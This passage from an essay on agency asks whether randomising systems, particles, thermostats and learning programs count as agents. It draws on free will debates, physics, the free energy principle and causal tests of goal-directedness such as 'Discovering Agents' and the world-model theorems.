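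A tie between options gives no comparable reason to randomise. Buridan's donkey starves because it cannot choose between two equally good piles of hay. Any way of picking one would save it, so always going left would work as well as tossing a coin.

Pigeons seem to randomise when the alternative is too much to remember. Icard describes experiments by Armando Machado (1993), in which pigeons pecked a left or a right key and got more food the more evenly they produced all the possible sequences of a given length. For single pecks, the best deterministic solution is to alternate, and the birds learned it. For pairs, it is to repeat left, left, right, right, which they learned with a little more difficulty. For sequences of three, it is to repeat LLLRLRRR, which no bird learned. Instead, almost all of them pecked in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tossing. Taken alone,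 this behaviour would look like the output of a device with no goal, but the same birds' success on the easier tasks suggests that they had one.

### Inside or outside the agent

Suppose the matching-pennies player hides a second coin in her hand, tosses it before each round and copies the result. Her policy is random if an observer counts this coin as part of her, but if the observer counts it as part of her surroundings, she is following a fixed rule to show whatever the coin shows. Abel and colleagues raise the same issue for learning programs. An observer could draw the agent's boundary around a program's random number generator and its whole neural network, or around only the last few layers of the network.

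They draw on Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, who shows how much can depend on such a choice. Jiang's own example concerns a generator on the other side of the boundary, in a simulated world. When a program learns to play a computer game, the game's chance events come from a generator in the computer's memory. If an observer counts the generator's state as part of the situation, chance disappears from the game. More generally, one can rewrite any random change as

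s′ = T(s, a, σ)

where s is the present situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, and σ is a random number drawn in advance. T is a fixed rule, so all the randomness is now in the starting conditions.

Redrawing the boundary changes which policy counts as optimal, though not what the program does. With σ included, the optimal policy is that of a player who knows every chance event in advance. Jiang gives a case where an ordinary learner would gain nothing by copying such a player. Good early moves make one of two hidden endings more likely, and each ending rewards a different final action. The learner can't see the ending, so it needs good early moves to make one ending more likely. The all-knowing player doesn't need them, because it sees which ending has come up and always picks the right action.

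The absent-minded driver's best policy also depends on whether his source of randomness can act as a memory. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a stored number, which changes with each draw. If the driver used such a generator, the stored number would differ between the two exits and so would amount to a memory. If he knew the generator would give "continue" and then "exit", he could follow it and get home every time, for a payoff of 4. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external aids that keep track of his position, and a generator inside his head would need the same restriction.

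The kicker has no time to consult a coin, so any randomness has to come from within him. Icard cites evidence that cells in the brain's cortex fire at a steady average rate but in an apparently random pattern, though it is still an open question whether people can draw on this when making choices. Whether the randomness comes from inside the kicker or from a coin affects whether an observer calls his policy random, but shooting left half the time suits him for the same reason either way.

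### Chance and control

Icard notes that a person who lets a coin decide gives up some authorship of the act. This can be a merit where fairness matters, but people are reluctant to let a coin decide when the stakes are high. Some philosophers think people could lose authorship in the same way without using a coin. Libertarians about free will hold that an act is free only if the past and the laws of nature did not determine it. According to the luck objection, an undetermined act is a matter of chance, so the agent lacks the control that freedom requires.

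Peter van Inwagen gave a well-known version in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), which Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing determines what she will do. God returns the universe to its state just before her decision and lets it run again, many times. Counting the original decision, she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays, and told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after a thousand. Van Inwagen argues that anyone who watched this would become convinced that the next result was a matter of chance, and that the original decision was too, because it was no different from the replays. He nevertheless believes in free will, and concludes that it is a mystery.

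Laura Ekstrom objects that "chance" has two meanings here. It can mean that an act had a probability below 1, or that it happened without purpose. Alice's lie is a chance event in the first sense, but only the second clearly rules out freedom. A poker player's bluff, for example, can have both a probability below 1 and a purpose.

Shabo restates the problem in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* with the example of Clara, who has to decide whether to turn a key and accept a bet. Scientists have secretly put a device in her brain that, when it works, scrambles her deliberation and makes her two choices equally likely. When it fails, she decides for herself, and by coincidence the two choices are again equally likely. Few people would say that the scrambled choice was up to her. Shabo challenges libertarians to explain why her choice was up to her when the device failed, given that if the decision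 were replayed many times, nothing before it would differ between the replays in which she turns the key and those in which she doesn't.

Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, disputes van Inwagen's earlier assumption that the proportion of lies would settle towards a fixed value, as the proportion of heads does for a coin. The law of large numbers guarantees this only for events that already have a fixed probability, and the replays were meant to establish that Alice's lying has one. Alice might lie once, then tell the truth nine times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times, and so on. The proportion of lies would keep swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11. If free acts have no probabilities, they are not the outputs of a random process. Buchak's reply removes the comparison with a coin, but it doesn't explain what control Alice has.

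Kane (1999), in *Responsibility, Luck, and Chance*, tries to supply that explanation for decisions in which a person is torn. A businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She tries both to make herself stop and help and to make herself go on, and each effort interferes with the other. Which one succeeds is undetermined, but either way she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Similarly, a man who slams his arm down on a glass table to break it can't escape blame by showing that the glass might have held. Information Philosopher's *Robert Kane's Libertarianism* contrasts such decisions with choices between options that a person has no good reason to prefer. Kane's account explains why either choice would be the businesswoman's own, but critics answer that it doesn't explain why she made one rather than the other,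 and that this difference still looks like luck.

Alfred Mele, who presses the luck objection without committing himself for or against libertarianism, has offered libertarians two other ways to respond. One concerns where chance enters a decision. Libertarian theories disagree about this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele suggests that chance might affect which considerations come to mind while a person deliberates, while her resulting judgement settles what she does. Alice might remember a promise in some replays and not in others, and her decision would follow from what she had remembered. She would then control the decision in the same way as someone in a deterministic world. But once she had made her judgement, she could not decide otherwise, and many libertarians think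 freedom requires that ability.

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele accepts that chance plays a part at the moment of decision but observes that people help set their own odds. Someone who has often resisted a temptation has made herself more likely to resist it again. A small child's first decisions owe much more to luck, but the child bears very little responsibility for them. The absent-minded driver has a simple form of this control, since he sets his probability of continuing at 2/3 but does not choose where he ends up. Shabo's challenge remains, because he asks whether the choice is up to Clara once the odds are fixed, even if she helped fix them.

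Even if the luck objection shows that undetermined acts are not free, someone may still have performed them. Shabo accepts that Clara acts when she turns the key for herself, and disputes only whether it was up to her which act she performed. The standard theory of action can also count her as acting, provided that her beliefs and desires can cause an act without making it certain.

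## A particle, and whether physics contains agents

A particle has no beliefs or desires, so on the standard theory of action it never acts, however unpredictable it is. But under one way of writing the laws of motion, a particle looks as if it is heading for a goal. Some physicists and neuroscientists have also proposed definitions of agency that require no mind, and a stone, a grain of dust or an electron might meet them.

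### A falling stone

Aristotle's followers held that a stone falls in order to reach its natural place at the centre of the world. An observer who assumes that the stone wants to reach the ground will usually be right about where it ends up. Newton's laws also predict its position and speed throughout the fall. If gravity accelerates the stone at 10 metres per second per second and we ignore the air, a stone dropped from 20 metres has fallen 5 metres after one second and lands after two, at 20 metres per second. The laws also work in cases where assuming a goal leads to the wrong prediction. The Moon is always falling towards the Earth but never reaches it. A stone on a shelf stays there, whereas an animal that wanted to get down would walk to the edge.

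Newton's laws work forwards from the stone's present position and speed. The principle of least action gives the same motion, but starts from both ends of the journey. In *A special lecture*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls learning it from a schoolteacher, who described a particle that someone throws and that then moves freely to another place. For every path it might take between the two places in the time available, one adds up the kinetic energy minus the potential energy from moment to moment:

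S = ∫ (½mv² − mgh) dt

The total S is called the action, and the particle follows the path with the least.

Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram stone straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. Consider paths that rise smoothly to a peak of H metres halfway through and come down in the same way. Their action is

S(H) = (4/3) × H × (H − 10)

The action is 0 if the stone stays in the hand or rises 10 metres, and −32 if it peaks at 4 or 6 metres. The action is lowest, at −33.3, when the peak is 5 metres, which is the height Newton's laws predict.

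The principle of least action requires only that tiny changes to the path leave the action almost unchanged. The word "least" is inaccurate, because if a weight bobs on a spring for more than half a cycle, some nearby paths have less action than the one it follows. The principle doesn't show that the stone compares possible routes and picks the one with the least action. In the eighteenth century, Pierre Louis Maupertuis took an early form of the principle as evidence of purpose in nature. *Mathematizing Metaphysics* (Veldman, 2023) argues that this view failed because nobody could model it coherently in mathematics, rather than because of a philosophical argument or an experiment.

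The physicist also puts the stone's supposed destination into the calculation. If somebody bats the stone aside in mid-flight, it doesn't turn back towards the hand, and the physicist has to enter a new end point. A bird carrying food to its nest would correct its course.

Philosophers still disagree about how the principle explains anything. Yemima Ben-Menahem argues that it no longer suggests purposes, because physicists can derive it from quantum theory, in which all the paths contribute but nearly cancel out except around the one we observe. Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, replies that a derived principle can still be explanatory in its own right. He treats it as a constraint on how a system develops over time, which explains the motion without being one of its causes. Even if he is right, such a constraint is very different from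 a goal, because the stone cannot fail to satisfy it.

### A grain in water

A grain of dust in still water jitters because molecules hit it unevenly from all sides. This is Brownian motion, and an observer who can't see the molecules can't predict it. Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, ask when a sequence of observations would look like the work of an agent to someone who only watches and remembers. They set aside what causes the observations, noting that people once attributed thunder and lightning to gods.

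They propose two criteria, apparent action and apparent goal-directedness. An apparent action occurs when the observer sees the same thing twice, with the same memory both times, but something different follows each time. The observer then suspects a hidden mechanism. The amount of apparent action is the entropy H(S′ | S, M), which measures how unpredictable the next observation S′ is given the present observation S and memory M. Apparent goal-directedness is the amount by which a standard compression program can shorten the record, since any pattern makes a record compressible.

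- The Brownian grain shows plenty of apparent action, but very little apparent goal-directedness.
- A thrown ball shows the reverse. An observer with no memory would see it pass the same height twice, once on its way up and once on its way down, and would suspect a hidden mechanism. Anyone who remembers the previous position can work out its speed and predict the rest. The equations of motion compress its path very well.
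- A thief guessing the combination of a safe shows both. Each attempt starts from the same position and continues differently, and the thief never tries a combination twice, which is a pattern.

Requiring both criteria therefore excludes the grain and the ball but admits the thief. It also excludes the fair coin and anyone who randomises as well as the coin does. Biehl and Polani accept this and note that an adversary who relies on luck can escape detection.

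The loaded coin is harder to exclude. If it lands heads 80 per cent of the time, each toss still has an entropy of 0.50 nats (0.72 bits), yet an ideal program could shorten a record of 1,000 tosses from 1,000 bits to about 722. A grain slightly denser than water is also both unpredictable and regular, because it jitters randomly while steadily sinking. Compression can detect regularity but can't show whether gravity or a plan produced it.

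### An electron and the free will theorem

The molecules around the grain might determine its every movement, even if nobody can track them. Quantum physics offers better candidates for events that nothing determines in advance. In *The Free Will Theorem*, Conway and Kochen (2006) argue that if experimenters have even a little free will, elementary particles have some too. By "free" they mean only that a choice or response is not a function of the past.

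Their proof concerns particles whose spin, a quantum property, has the value 1. An electron has spin 1/2, but they say that a similar proof using three such particles would cover it. They rely on three axioms:

- SPIN: if an experimenter measures the square of the particle's spin along three perpendicular directions, the answers are always two 1s and a 0, in some order.
- TWIN: it is possible to prepare two distant particles that give the same answer whenever experimenters measure them along the same direction.
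- FIN: there is a finite limit to how fast information can travel.

The theorem is that, given these axioms, if the information accessible to the experimenters does not determine which directions they measure, then the information accessible to the particles does not determine their responses.

In *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, Conway and Kochen (2008) replace FIN with a weaker axiom, MIN. Experimenter A measures one particle along any of 40 sets of three perpendicular directions, while experimenter B measures the other along any of 33 single directions. The experimenters are too far apart for light to pass between them during the measurements. Under MIN, each can choose freely, and neither particle's response depends on the choice made at the other end. Conway and Kochen prove that SPIN, TWIN and MIN together imply that a particle's response to the triple measurement is not a function of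 anything earlier. This holds in every inertial frame, that is, for all observers moving at constant velocity, even though they can disagree about which of two distant events came first.

The proof is by contradiction. If the past fixed the responses, there would be a definite response, 0 or 1, for each direction B might choose. By TWIN, A's particle would have to give the same responses, and by SPIN, every perpendicular triple of directions would need two 1s and a 0. Kochen and Ernst Specker showed in the 1960s that some sets of directions can't be assigned 0s and 1s in this way, and these 33 directions are such a set.

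Critics object to the theorem's starting point. Landsman (2016), in *On the notion of free will in the Free Will Theorem*, points out that the theorem seems to depend on an undefined notion of free will, which makes it vulnerable as a proof of indeterminism. *Free will in the Free Will Theorem* (2025) argues that the theorem is circular, because anyone who assumes that an experimenter can make an undetermined choice has already assumed indeterminism. A reformulation in *Constraints on determinism* (2014) leaves out the freedom of particles and states that determinism, freely chosen measurements, the observed results, and each side's independence from the other's choice cannot all hold.

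In *On the Free Will Theorem*, Kochen (2022) tries to avoid the problem by removing the experimenter's choice. If a rule fixed the second particle's responses, an experimenter or a computer could go through the 40 triples in a set order, stop at the first for which the rule predicts an impossible result, and measure that one. Kochen concludes that the past does not determine the particle's response, whether or not people have free will.

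But a response that the past doesn't determine may simply be random. Conway and Kochen deny this. They argue that adding randomness to a theory makes no difference, because one could draw all the random numbers in advance and the response would again be a function of the past. Rewriting a random change as a fixed rule plus a number drawn beforehand works well enough for a computer game, but Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009) show in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?* why it fails here. Each of the 40 × 33 = 1,320 combinations of measurements has its own list of random results. Picking the right list requires knowing what both experimenters chose, and MIN rules that out.

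The problem disappears if the results are instead drawn at random when the measurements happen. In a simple model from Goldstein and colleagues, each of the three possible results for A has probability 1/3, and B gets a 1 with probability 2/3, whatever either of them chooses. Their results for the same direction always match. This random process satisfies SPIN, TWIN and their reading of MIN, so the theorem excludes only deterministic theories. Goldstein and colleagues add that this conclusion was not new, since it follows from John Bell's work in 1964.

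Conway and Kochen also maintain that free behaviour can be twinned while random behaviour cannot. The model of Goldstein and colleagues is a counterexample, unless "random" means that the two results must be independent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that "freshly-generated randomness theorem" would be a better name for their free will theorem. Kochen accepts that a single electron's spin measurements form a random sequence, and that deciding by coin toss does nothing to establish free will. He thinks the correlations between particles matter more. But a correlation only limits which pairs of results can occur, and gives neither particle a reason to produce one result rather than another.

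*Quantum Mechanics* (2010), a thesis on the foundations of the subject, distinguishes making a choice, which is an act, from indeterminism, which can be entirely passive. The luck objection questions whether even a person who has reasons for an undetermined choice controls it. An electron's behavior is also undetermined, but the electron has no reasons for it.

### Goals as predictions

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, begins with the boundary between a system and its surroundings. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the two statistically. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, the inside carries no further information about the outside:

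P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

The usual example is a cell's membrane, which has some parts that respond to the surroundings and others that act on them. According to the principle, one can describe anything that maintains such a boundary as if its internal states were beliefs about the outside and it were keeping its surprise low.

Surprise has an exact meaning here. If a creature gave an observation x the probability p(x) beforehand, its surprise at x is −ln p(x). Suppose a creature thinks winter and summer equally likely, and expects to feel cold on 80 per cent of winter days and 20 per cent of summer days. The overall probability of feeling cold is 0.5, so when it does, its surprise is 0.69 nats. It should now believe that it is winter with probability 0.8. For large problems, working out the correct belief takes too much computation, so the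 theory uses an approximate belief q and a quantity called variational free energy:

F = (distance of q from the correct belief) − ln p(x)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two beliefs are the same. If the creature keeps its belief at fifty-fifty, F is 0.92. If it changes to the correct belief, F falls to 0.69, which equals the surprise. On this theory, perception is the lowering of F by changing the belief.

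Active inference extends the idea to action. The creature has a goal distribution g, which gives high probabilities to the observations it would like to receive. Levine describes a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37 °C. Cold is surprising under g, so the creature puts on a coat. Suppose g gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1, and the creature will be warm with probability 0.95 in a coat and 0.3 without one. Its expected surprise is 0.22 nats with the coat and 1.64 without. The creature picks a policy with low expected free energy, which is the expected surprise minus the information it expects to gain about its surroundings.

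Apart from the information term, active inference describes the decision-theoretic agent in different notation. Minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility with U(x) = ln g(x), so the old difficulty remains. If g makes every observation equally likely, every policy has the same expected surprise, and a fair coin pursues this "goal" perfectly. An ordinary utility maximiser values information only for its usefulness, while an active inference agent values it directly. This helps answer the well-known objection that a creature trying to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Levine notes that the goal distribution is the other part of the answer, since an empty room is surprising under the goal distribution of a creature that wants food.

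If everything with a boundary fits the description, many things that nobody considers agents may fit it too. Beni and Friston (2024) agree in *Carving teleology at its joints*, but they distinguish systems by whether they can plan. They hold that the weather and evolution can minimise free energy from moment to moment, and that particles which follow paths of least action have a rudimentary kind of goal-directedness. But they argue that only systems that model what would happen if they acted differently can plan. On this view people have goals and the weather does not. The falling stone is also excluded because it doesn't plan, though an observer could point that out without mentioning free energy.

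Critics question whether the blankets are real. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish a blanket in a scientist's model from a physical boundary in the world, and argue that proponents conflate the two. For example, suppose a forecaster's model makes tomorrow's weather depend on the past only through today's. Today's weather is then a blanket between yesterday's and tomorrow's, but it isn't a physical boundary.

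The mathematics has also drawn criticism. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that different papers had used definitions of a Markov blanket that are not equivalent, and found a counterexample to the original central result. They allow that the general ideas may still be worth pursuing. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examined linear systems with random noise, which are some of the simplest systems to which the principle should apply. They found that the necessary conditions held only within a very narrow range of parameter settings, and that the systems meeting those conditions lacked the asymmetry between sensing and acting that is normal in living things.

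Defenders have replied to both lines of criticism. *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022) answers the charge that they mistake a model for the world by presenting the principle openly as a theory of modelling, which describes systems that look to an observer as if they modelled their surroundings. This position is coherent, but it gives up any claim to have found agents in nature independently of an observer. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) addresses the complaint that flames and organisms exchange matter with their surroundings and have no fixed edge. It replies that the critics are thinking of fixed blankets, and that a blanket that moves with the object can handle such cases. If this works, it gives a flame a boundary but not a goal, and so meets at most one of the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for an agent.

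### Interaction or modelling

Physicists often say that "an agent" compresses a gas or measures a particle. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, observes that it makes no difference to the gas whether a person pushes a piston or the wind pushes the air down a mountainside. In either case, the agent is whatever cause the physicist doesn't trace back any further. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an agent in an account of the Moon's surface, but need not be one in an account of the meteorite's orbit.

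This is agency in a very wide sense, and Rovelli distinguishes several kinds. The meteorite is an external agent. A computer that controls a door is an internal agent, because we could reconstruct how it works. A person deciding whether to open the door is an independent agent, whose internal workings are too complex to reconstruct. Rovelli also has a category of "random agent" for systems governed by genuine probabilities, so on this account a random process can certainly be an agent. An electron would qualify. (He names supernatural agents, which would break the laws of physics, only to set them aside.)

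Rovelli also asks what it costs, physically, to make a choice. Imagine a hot body in contact with colder surroundings that consist of N parts. Every so often, some heat passes from the body to one of the parts, which stays measurably warmer for a while. Beforehand, nobody who knows only the temperatures can tell which part it will be. With eight parts, the event produces log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and Rovelli argues that an increase in entropy must pay for them. For a choice between two options, the condition is

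C × ΔT ≫ k × T

where C is the body's heat capacity, ΔT is how much hotter it is than its surroundings, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If everything is at the same temperature, no choice is possible.

The model uses the flow of heat from hot to cold to explain why choices affect the future and not the past. But the choice it describes is like the roll of a die, and it makes no difference to the hot body which part gets the heat. Rovelli says that when a chess computer picks a move by following its rules, the choice itself produces no entropy, because the rules fully account for it. So the better a system's reasons explain its choice, the less that choice resembles the one in the model.

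Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, object that if everything that interacts is an agent, the word "agent" adds nothing to "interaction". They require an agent to process information about its surroundings, organise it into a model, and use the model in later interactions. The model can be as crude as sorting inputs into categories. An elementary particle has no parts with which to organise information, so it doesn't qualify. An atom can qualify if a physicist treats it as a collection of particles, but not if they treat it as a single thing.

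Barzegar and colleagues set a very low threshold for agency. They allow that even one electron could in principle count, if it sorted its interactions by means of its position and spin and this informed what it did next. They admit that this is counterintuitive and consider raising the threshold. The difficulty is the word "use", because they count stored information as used when it informs later interactions. A falling stone's speed carries information about how long it has been falling and affects how hard it hits the ground, so it arguably meets that test. They would presumably deny that the stone is using a model, but to exclude it, their definition would have to require that an agent can get things wrong.

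## A thermostat and the test of changing its world

A thermostat can fail in a way that a falling stone can't. If someone sets it to 20 degrees and the room stays at 15, something has gone wrong. An observer could describe a working thermostat as a device that follows the rule "turn the heater on when the room is below 20 degrees", or as an agent that wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the heater will warm it. The two descriptions are about equally short and make the same prediction at every temperature, so the thermostat is the classic borderline case of agency.

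Behavioural measures don't settle whether a thermostat is an agent. When the triangle headed for a balloon, a single goal replaced a long list of moves. A thermostat has only two situations, too cold and warm enough, and two outputs, so there is no long list to replace. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to Orseau and colleagues' method, arguing that the policy of a system with so few options is already too short to compress. MEG gives the thermostat 0.69 nats per decision, the maximum for two options, but it gives a two-headed coin the same score.

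Their other objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water completely, so its behavior alone doesn't distinguish it from something that wants the water to stop.

### Acting differently in a different world

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe would stay the same size if someone fitted a wider pipe, and water would flow past it. So the firm is an agent and the rock isn't, even if the firm is currently making as much profit as possible and the rock is blocking the pipe completely.

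They illustrate the definition with another mouse, which starts in the middle of a row of three squares and runs left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, and this mouse can't see it beforehand. If it runs right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. A change to the ice or the cheese can reverse which way it should run:

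| Reaches the side it chose | Cheese is on the right | Success if it runs right | Success if it runs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

In the third row, the mouse usually slips, so it should run left in order to end up on the right.

The model has two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe a single trial: which way the mouse runs, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that describes how it is generally determined. These are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice, and how often the cheese is on each side. An experimenter who moves the cheese once, after the mouse has learned its habits, changes only an object-level variable. The mouse has no way to adapt, so its failure to do so shows nothing. To change a mechanism variable, the experimenter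 alters the ice or the placing of the cheese for a whole series of trials and gives the mouse time to learn.

The test then has three steps.

1. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and see whether the mouse's policy changes. A mouse that wants cheese will respond to changes in both the ice and the cheese.
2. Break the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse should stop responding to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
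3. Break the link between the mouse's choice and its position, for example by carrying it to a random square. It should now stop responding to where the cheese is, which shows that it was responding because of what its choice would bring about.

The third step excludes things that change for other reasons. A wooden door sticks more often if the climate becomes damper, but it would swell just as much if its sticking had no effect on anything.

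The test applies to the policy rather than to individual outputs, so a policy with random outputs can pass. The matching-pennies player passes because she shows heads less often when a match on heads costs her more. A fair coin fails, as do the loaded coin and the two-headed coin that scored well on MEG, because none of them changes its odds when heads becomes worth less.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure finds every decision and every goal in a model and adds no false ones. The assumptions are strong. For example, agents always play optimally and break ties consistently. Another is that only decisions respond to a change for the sake of its consequences, which comes close to assuming the definition itself. The proof therefore shows that the procedure works in a world of ideal players and passive objects, but not that everything it picks out in the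 real world is an agent. The procedure is also known to fail when a person and a robot share the same utility, because it treats them as a single agent.

### Rewiring the thermostat

Levine applies the test to a thermostat by connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room falls to 19 degrees, the thermostat turns the air conditioner on. This makes the room colder, so the thermostat keeps the air conditioner running. On a hot day, when the air conditioner would help, the thermostat leaves it off. The thermostat's actions now have the opposite effect, but its policy hasn't changed, so it is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

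A person who doesn't know that a plumber has swapped the taps will turn the wrong one, notice that the water is cold, and try the other. The thermostat also has no advance information about its new wiring, and it receives similar evidence of the change, since the temperature falls whenever its output is on. But it has no means of using that evidence.

A few extra parts would solve this problem by letting a thermostat record whether the room got warmer or colder after it turned its output on, and reverse its rule if necessary. It might still fail if somebody moved its sensor to the next room, so whether a system passes depends on which changes the experimenter tries. In a series of posts on causality and AI safety, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues therefore treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it does afterwards, which changes to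 its surroundings it can handle, and which new goals it can take on. They also consider how many options and how much influence it has, and they rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. Their approach gives the thermostat a little agency, whereas the 2022 definition gives it none.

The verdict also changes if an observer includes the people who made the thermostat as part of the system. If they had known that it would control an air conditioner, they would have designed it to switch on when the room was too hot. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. They reach the same conclusion about programs that learn from rewards. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, such a program usually won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but training it in the altered world would have produced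 a different policy. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Evolution can play the same role. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations.

But nearly every artefact passes the test on these terms. If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, he would have chosen a larger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together count as an agent. A cheat who loads a coin to land heads would have loaded it to land tails if tails had paid. The rock and the coin do none of the adapting, so it is simpler to call the plumber and the cheat agents and the objects their tools. The thermostat can be called a tool too. Including the creation process is more useful for the program that learned from rewards,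 because no person chose its policy. An observer who ignored the training could not explain why the program does so well.

A rival method in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) ignores how a machine came into existence. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting on incomplete information.) The observer considers only the machine and looks for a consistent way to read its internal states as beliefs about things it can't observe directly. This avoids crediting the rock with the plumber's foresight, but it is permissive in another way, because even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing the hidden facts.

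### What success in many worlds requires

To keep a room at 20 degrees however somebody rewired the house, a thermostat would need to respond to what was connected to what. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) shows only that some optimal controller responds to the state of the system by a fixed rule, which could be trivial. This is much weaker than the common reading of the theorem, that any good controller must have a model of what it controls. An ordinary thermostat, for example, controls a room well with a one-line rule.

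Richens and Everitt get a stronger conclusion by requiring success under interventions. In their set-up, an agent makes one decision after seeing some of the variables in its surroundings, and the observer knows its utility function. Each intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to "yes" or adding 5 to it. The experimenter can also choose between interventions at random, or hide some variables from the agent. The agent knows which intervention is in force but can't practise under it before deciding. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible under that intervention.

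For example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on them, so to make good decisions she must already know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms are related.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under every such intervention, its policies determine the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its utility. If its regret never exceeds δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The converse holds because anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy from it.

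The proof uses the points at which the agent switches decisions, as in the earlier example of a doctor who changes treatments when a hidden condition becomes more common. Suppose one drug cures half of all patients, and a second cures 20 per cent of patients without the condition and an unknown proportion of those with it. If the doctor switches to the second drug once half the patients have the condition, she must think that it cures 80 per cent of them, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If she waits until 60 per cent have the condition, she must think that it cures 70 per cent of them.

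The theorems hold for almost all decision problems, except in rare coincidences, such as when two effects cancel exactly. They also require that the best decision depends on the surroundings, and that the decision does not change the parts of the surroundings that the utility depends on. A forecaster meets the second requirement because predicting rain doesn't cause it, but a thermostat doesn't, because its heater changes the temperature. Levine introduces the theorem with the rewired thermostat, although strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover it. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the theorem to such cases.

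Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that do change their surroundings. Their agent accepts any goal that consists of up to n steps in a fixed order, or of a choice between several such sequences. On every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They assume that the world has a finite number of states, that one can get from any state to any other, that the laws of the world don't change, and that the agent always sees the current state. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. For n greater than 1, an observer who knows the agent's policy can estimate P with an error of at most

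√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error is therefore of order 1/√n. If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. An agent whose chance of success is half the best possible must handle goals about twice as long to guarantee the same accuracy.

The observer gets these estimates by offering the agent something like a series of bets. Suppose an old heater lights on 70 per cent of attempts. Before trying it 100 times, the agent must commit to one of two goals, either at most k successes or more than k. A capable agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. It will switch when k is near 70, which shows how reliable it thinks the heater is.

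The formula gives no estimate when n is 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could estimate these probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only at goals for the very next step, because such a policy places no limits on them. A thermostat with a dial accepts many goals, but none requires it to do one thing before another, so neither theorem implies that it has a model of the house.

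The 2025 proof also assumed that the agent never randomises. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both this assumption and the assumption that the agent sees everything. Agents that randomise must also learn about their world, although the guaranteed estimates are less accurate and δ must be below 1/2. The bets on the heater show why δ has this limit. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two goals would succeed half the time, whatever the heater was like. No agent can succeed more than twice as often, so the coin-tosser always does at least half as well as the best agent. Only an agent that does better than this has to know something about the heater.

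These theorems prove less about agency than their titles suggest. An agent "contains" a model only in the sense that someone who could question it without limit could reconstruct the model from its choices. Levine notes that the 2024 theorem doesn't show whether or how the agent represents the model internally. Having a causal model also doesn't make something an agent, since a physics textbook has one but doesn't act. And a system can pass the test of Kenton and colleagues while falling far short of the theorems' requirements. A mouse that adapts to where the cheese is, but never to the ice, still responds to the consequences of its actions, but its behaviour reveals nothing about the ice.

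### Whether the verdict depends on the observer

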